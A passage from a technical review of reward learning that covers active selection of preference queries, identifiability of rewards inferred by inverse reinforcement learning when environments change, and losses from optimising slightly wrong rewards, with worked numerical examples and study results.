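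Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee for any set of pairs. It works in rounds and drops each pair once its order is clear. At the end it must repeat all its queries, because the confidence intervals are valid only for queries chosen without using the answers. The main term of its label count is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method. This guarantee also weakens when answers are near-certain. By their formula, the factor is about 2.8 if no difference exceeds 3, but about 370 if differences go up to 8.

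Zhao and Jun report that their methods improved on earlier ones with both real and synthetic preference data. But getting every pair right is an odd use of labels if the aim is a good policy, because the closest pairs need the most labels and getting them wrong does the least harm. SURE and OPRIDE tend to leave such pairs unresolved. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model trained on it.

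### Well-chosen questions and real people

Some of the largest savings come from simulated people. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulate users of an assistive robot, such as an exoskeleton, who compare its latest control setting with the previous one. They counted how many questions a learner needs before it predicts the users' preferences with 10% errors:

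| How the learner picks questions | Questions | Time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 32 hours |
| Information gain | 563 | 19 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 14 hours |

Information gain is the uncertainty about an answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward. If half of the plausible rewards give a 95% chance that the first option is preferred and the other half give a 95% chance that the second is, the gain is 0.71 bits. If they all give each option a 50% chance, the gain is zero. Boundary lookahead also accounts for how well the learner can predict a setting's effect on the user. It picks the setting that, if tried, would most reduce the uncertainty about other settings that are hard to rank against the current one.

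Part of the saving therefore comes from learning about the device, which a learner with a fixed collection can't do. The simulated users also make the task easier, because each has a single reward that depends only on outcomes the learner measures. When Park and Collins hid some of those outcomes, the errors rose sharply. Information gain lost its advantage as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number it needed more questions than random choice.

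Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used recorded segments from 12 simulated control tasks. After eight initial labels, the learner chose 60 pairs of segments to ask about from 150,000 possible pairs. They compared choosing by information gain with choosing at random for five ways of representing a neural reward model's uncertainty. With synthetic answers, 5 to 15% of which were wrong, information gain did significantly better than random choice for three of the five.

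Their own method wasn't among the three. It tracks the plausible weights of the network in a space of only 200 dimensions and updates them after every answer. Choosing questions instead of asking random ones raised its score, which measures how quickly it learned to predict answers, by only 0.01 (p = 0.077). How the learner used the answers mattered more than which questions it asked, since the method scored about 0.04 higher with random questions than a standard ensemble of networks did with well-chosen ones.

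Zhou and Biyik then repeated the test with crowd-sourced human labels. None of the five methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. They suspect this is because the annotators' preferences differed from one another, while their method is designed for a single annotator. That is plausible, but the human answers also differed from the synthetic ones in other ways.

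Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had better results with people. In their scenario, a robot has learned to carry a mug of coffee from demonstrations that neglected one feature of the task, such as the distance to a bystander. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, assumes that irrelevant ones have zero weight, and learns the weight of the neglected one from scratch. Because it chooses questions by information gain, it then asks about that feature. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on it.

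Twelve people answered ten questions for each of two tasks, with and without the corrected starting point and with and without the explanation. Correcting the starting point and adding the explanation each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and using both helped more than using either alone. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

This doesn't contradict the crowd-sourced result. The study shows that better assumptions and clearer instructions help, but it didn't compare chosen questions with random ones, because the robot chose its questions by information gain in all four conditions. The researchers also told all participants the same four objectives, showed them three good trajectories and scored the result against a reward fixed in advance, so differences in taste could have little effect. The robot had exact information about which feature the demonstrations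 had neglected, which in practice it would have to infer.

The explanations did less well in simulation. For simulated people who started with one neglected feature, explanations helped over the first few questions, and then the learned reward got worse. Without an explanation, a simulated person weighs all the features correctly, so telling them to consider only one discards information. Real people may be unable to keep four objectives in mind while watching two clips. If so, an explanation loses little information and makes their answers more reliable.

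The same weakness could explain why chosen questions failed with the crowd. If a learner's model assumes 95% agreement but real people reach only 70%, an answer provides 0.12 bits instead of the predicted 0.71. Unreliable answers make random questions less informative too, but any small advantage that chosen questions keep would be easy to miss with 60 labels. Zhou and Biyik's explanation calls for separate reward models for different people, while this one calls for better questions or a more realistic model of errors.

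A fifth condition in Merker and colleagues' study, with randomly drawn pairs and the same instructions, would have helped to distinguish these two explanations. If chosen questions had outperformed random ones under those instructions, the mixture of annotators would be the more likely reason for the crowd-sourced result. If they had not, even though all the annotators were pursuing the same objectives, the more likely reason would be the learner's model of how people answer.

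## Optimising an inferred reward and moving it to a new environment

Many rewards usually fit even unlimited data, and whether this matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues count the data f(R) as sufficient for computing g(R) if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂).

### One use that passes and one that fails

Suppose g(R) is the set of optimal policies for the reward R on the six-cell floor. Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories from the same floor determine g(R), because all the rewards that fit them have the same optimal policies. Recordings of an optimal robot also determine g(R) if the robot takes every optimal action with positive probability.

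Suppose a crate blocks the top row, and the only data are recordings of the optimal robot from before. Any penalty above 1 for the hot plate explains why it took the detour. If the penalty is 2, crossing the plate returns 2 and waiting at the wall returns −5, so the robot should cross. If the penalty is 2,000, crossing returns −1,996 and the robot should wait. The two rewards produce the same recordings but different best policies on the blocked floor, so the recordings aren't enough to determine whether the robot should cross.

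The same recordings can be insufficient even without a crate. An engineer can't use them to determine whether a robot that always crosses the plate is better than one that never arrives, because both answers are consistent with the recordings. The recordings identify the best policy on this floor, but not how the other policies rank.

### When the transitions change

A theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows how badly a change of environment can go. Let τ₁ be the old transition function, τ₂ the new one, R₁ the true reward and L(s,a) any function at all. Then there is a reward R₂ with two properties:

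- Under τ₁, it has the same expected value as R₁ for every state and action.
- Under τ₂, its expected value is L(s,a) wherever τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

For example, suppose a robot tosses parcels onto a shelf and half of them land. The true reward is 1 for a parcel that lands and 0 for a miss. An upgrade then raises the success rate to 60%.

| Reward | Parcel lands | Parcel misses | Average at 50% | Average at 60% |
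|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Candidate A | −52 | 53 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Candidate B | 498 | −497 | 0.5 | 100 |

Before the upgrade, all three rewards give a toss the same average, so a robot that maximises expected return behaves identically under them. After the upgrade, the average is very low under candidate A and very high under candidate B. The same proof works for any action whose next-state probabilities change. The required averages before and after the change give two linear equations in the rewards of the possible next states. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

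The theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards. If the engineer knows that they lie between 0 and 1, the average reward after the upgrade must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, which is still a wide enough range to reverse a decision. For example, a reward of 0 for landing and 1 for missing also fits the old behaviour, and with those rewards the robot would stop tossing parcels if it could earn a guaranteed 0.5 by placing them by hand.

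Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that however close τ₁ and τ₂ are, some of the rewards that fit an agent's behaviour differ from each other as much as possible under τ₂. Their distance measure compares how rewards rank policies. The same is true if the discount factor changes, as long as actions have some effect on the next state.

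These results apply to data that depend only on expected rewards, such as the policy of an optimal or a noisy agent. Preference labels transfer better, because a person who compares recordings can see whether the parcel landed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labels determine the reward of each reachable transition up to potential shaping. Shaping that uses the actual next state doesn't change which policies are optimal under any transition probabilities, so the reward remains usable when only the probabilities of those transitions change. But the labels contain no information about outcomes that used to be impossible, such as the upgraded arm throwing a parcel over the shelf.

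### Rewards that depend only on state and action

If the reward can't depend on the next state, a toss has one reward whether or not the parcel lands, and candidates A and B disappear. The remaining freedom for a noisy agent is potential shaping, in the averaged form γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s). The average uses the old transitions. In the new environment, the extra terms no longer cancel along a trajectory, and each step keeps an error of

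γ(E_old[Φ(s')] − E_new[Φ(s')]).

This error is small if the transitions change little and the potential isn't large. For example, if γ = 0.9, the potential is 10 higher in one of two next states, and their probabilities shift by 0.1, the error is 0.9 per step.

Skalse and colleagues warn that the restriction may be false. It is false in the parcel example, because the true reward depends on where the parcel ends up. A learner that assigns 0.5 to every toss is correct before the upgrade, but will keep using 0.5 after the true average rises to 0.6. An engineer can avoid this error by adding "parcel on shelf" as a state, provided the recordings show when the parcel is there.

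### Data from several environments

Cao and colleagues showed that an observer can identify a state-action reward up to a constant from two noisy experts who share it but act in different environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) found in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this isn't enough when the observer has only finite recordings.

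In their counterexample, an expert moves between states 0 and 1 and gets a reward of 1 for each step in state 1. Its actions have no effect in the first environment. In the second, their only effect is that one action in state 0 raises the probability of staying there from 0.25 to 0.25 + β. For any positive β, knowing both policies exactly is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. But if β is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9, the expert picks the better action in state 0 only 50.2% of the time. Under the reversed reward, −1 for each step in state 1, it would pick that same action 49.8% of the time. An observer would need at least tens of thousands of visits to state 0 to tell the two rewards apart.

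The mistake starts to hurt performance in a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in state 1. By my calculation from their set-up, an agent with the true reward stays 66% of the time, compared with 36% for one with the reversed reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with the angles between the sets of reward changes that can't be detected from expert behaviour in each environment. If the angles are large enough, a reward that nearly fits both experts transfers to an environment with any transitions. They also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers when the transitions change slightly.

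Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration. The learner first cycles through all the environments, then repeatedly picks the one where the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

The tests used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 expert trajectories from a set of 10 environments and was then tested in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the largest shortfall from the best policy, multiplied by 100. The first row is for a version that skips the initial cycle.

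| Method | Training environments evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen by the learner | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, environments taken in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copied behaviour, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the expert's actions, although transfer is the usual reason for learning a reward. Choosing the environments helped most when some were much more informative than others. In a separate test with 100 mazes, a learner that chose its mazes needed 20 trajectories to match the result it got from 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who wanders evenly through such a maze shows that all the ordinary cells have the same reward.

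Villin and colleagues' guarantee for a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories. The second is a bias from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the training environments reveals. More demonstrations in the training environments can't reduce this bias. The method assumes a linear reward, a known noise level and environments small enough to list every state.

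### Small average errors and large losses

Optimisation can cause harm even if the environment stays the same. A learner with finite data makes errors, and it usually measures them on trajectories like those it learned from. Suppose 1,000 recordings of the six-cell robot contain 600 detours, 399 straight routes and one run of ten bumps against the wall. The fitted reward is correct except that it gives each bump +1 instead of −0.5. The run of bumps then has a fitted return of 10, but its true return is −5.

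That is an error of 15 on one recording in 1,000, or 0.015 on average. But an agent that maximises the fitted reward will choose the bumps and earn −5 instead of 3. A test on 100 new recordings from the same source would probably miss the problem, since there is a 90% chance that none contains a run of bumps.

Let ε be the average absolute error in the return over the recordings. Suppose that neither the best policy nor the chosen one produces any trajectory more than C times as often as it occurs in the recordings. The average error under each policy is then at most Cε. The chosen policy has the highest fitted return, so its true return falls short of the best policy's by at most the sum of the two errors, 2Cε. With C = 1,000, ε would have to be below 0.0005 to guarantee a shortfall below 1.

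The errors can mislead an optimiser even if they don't systematically favour bad behaviour. Suppose 1,000 rarely recorded behaviours all have a true return of 0, and the learner's errors on them are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An optimiser searches for the highest estimate, which will be about 3.2 on average among these behaviours, slightly above the detour's 3.

Comparing the fitted reward with the true one number by number can be misleading too. For an agent with one state and two actions, a true reward of (0.001, 0) and a fitted reward of (0, 0.001) are almost the same, but optimising them leads to opposite actions. Skalse and Abate use a STARC distance, which first removes every difference that doesn't affect how policies rank. It subtracts potential shaping and shifts of reward between possible next states, then scales both rewards to the same length. In this example,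 the rewards become (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which have the maximum distance of 1.

The distance d bounds the loss from optimisation. Write J₁(π) for the value of policy π under the true reward R₁. If the fitted reward R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂),

where U is a constant for the environment. Unlike an average over recordings, the distance counts every action in every state. But computing it requires the true reward, so it is useful for theory and for test suites in which the designer knows the hidden reward.

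### Coverage, pessimism and new labels

Recordings that cover a wider range of behaviour make such errors easy to detect in testing. If a tenth of the recordings were runs of bumps, the same mistake would raise the average error from 0.015 to 1.5. But the learner also needs labels for the unusual behaviour, and a large environment has far more kinds of bad behaviour than anyone can label.

A pessimistic learner instead subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. If the penalty for a trajectory seen only once is 13, the estimate for the bumps drops from 10 to −3 and the robot takes the detour. But the penalty also applies to good behaviour that is rare. If the recordings had contained only one detour, its estimate would have dropped to −10, and the robot would have crossed the hot plate. Pessimism also depends on a sound estimate of uncertainty, which a learner doesn't have if its features leave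 out something important.

If new labels are collected after optimisation, people can judge the behaviour that the optimiser has found. People shown the bumps and the detour would almost always choose the detour, and a few answers would correct the reward. The agent may then find another behaviour that the reward overrates, so one round may not be enough. A physical robot also has to carry out each bad behaviour before anyone can reject it.

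New labels correct the reward mainly in the states the current agent visits. A new agent starts with different mistakes, which may not have been labelled. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) points out that earlier studies had mostly judged a learned reward by the agent trained alongside it. This test can miss rewards that fail to train a new agent from scratch, and the paper studies these failures in small tabular environments and in continuous control.

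### Slightly wrong models of behaviour

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how far an inferred reward can be from the true one when the observer's model of the agent is slightly wrong.

Some errors, such as a wrong noise level, do no harm. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate also show that an observer who treats the agent as Boltzmann-rational will infer a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the agent tries every action and takes the best ones most often, even if its mistakes follow some other pattern. Real people are much more likely to meet these conditions than to follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. However, the result covers only the best policy in the same environment, and the ranking of the other policies can still be wrong.

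The results are much worse if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. However small the error, the observer can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

In the two-state world, a small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a reward that reverses the agent's preference. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.51 picks state A 80% of the time, and the observer assumes a factor of 0.50. One reward that fits the agent's choices under this assumption gives 1.39 for picking A, adds 277 for every step that starts in B, and subtracts 138.5 for every action that leads to B. At 0.50, the two large terms cancel. At the correct factor of 0.51, they don't quite cancel, and an agent with this reward picks B 80% of the time.

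Rewards of 277 are implausible when a reward of 1.39 explains the behaviour. If the observer rules out potentials larger than 4, the same error in the discount factor can reduce the 80% to no less than 79.3%. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards, but warn that it must contain the true reward. I think their theorems show that a good model of behaviour isn't enough without some knowledge of which rewards are plausible. The discount factor may also be hard to get right, since published estimates for people vary widely.

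Their result on small errors in the observed policy needs a similar qualification. They prove that, in any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, two policies can be almost identical while the rewards behind them rank all policies in opposite order. The proof uses rewards close to zero, under which an agent acts almost at random. An observer can exclude such rewards by assuming that the agent has reasonably strong preferences.

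### Choosing a reward for its intended use

*On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes a way to choose a reward when the data don't meet the sufficiency condition and no more can be collected. The learner picks the reward with the smallest worst-case error in the intended use, even if that reward doesn't fit the data.

In their example, a driver who is late drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. The driver may always speed, or may speed only when late. Choosing either explanation to predict the driver's speed on a day with time to spare could give an error of 50 km/h. Predicting 75 km/h limits the error to 25 km/h, although the driver would not drive at that speed under either explanation.

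If the error behaves like an ordinary distance, adopting a reward that doesn't fit the data, instead of one that does, can at best halve the worst-case error. It can help much more when the aim is to choose a policy. Suppose an agent chooses between left, middle and right, and the data leave two possible rewards, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If the agent optimises (1, 1, 0), it may go left, where it gets no reward under (0, 1, 1). The reward (0, 1, 0) doesn't fit the data, but an agent that optimises it goes to the middle, which is optimal under both possible rewards.

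A reward chosen for one purpose may be poor for another. For example, a prediction that a driver will travel at 75 km/h doesn't help someone who only wants to know whether the driver will break the speed limit.

Lazzati and Metelli also give algorithms that estimate how much better one policy is than another. The algorithms find the smallest and largest differences in return that are consistent with the data and report the midpoint. On a simulated road with three kinds of object, six pieces of feedback were consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint was 0.20 and the true difference was 0.39, so the estimate had the correct sign. But the data alone didn't establish which policy was better, because the interval includes zero.

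The half-width of that interval, 0.82, is the worst-case error, and the learner can calculate it without knowing the true reward. If this error is too large for the task, the learner needs more feedback or a stronger assumption about how people produced their feedback. A stronger assumption never increases the calculated error, but the learner can't tell from the calculation whether the assumption is false.
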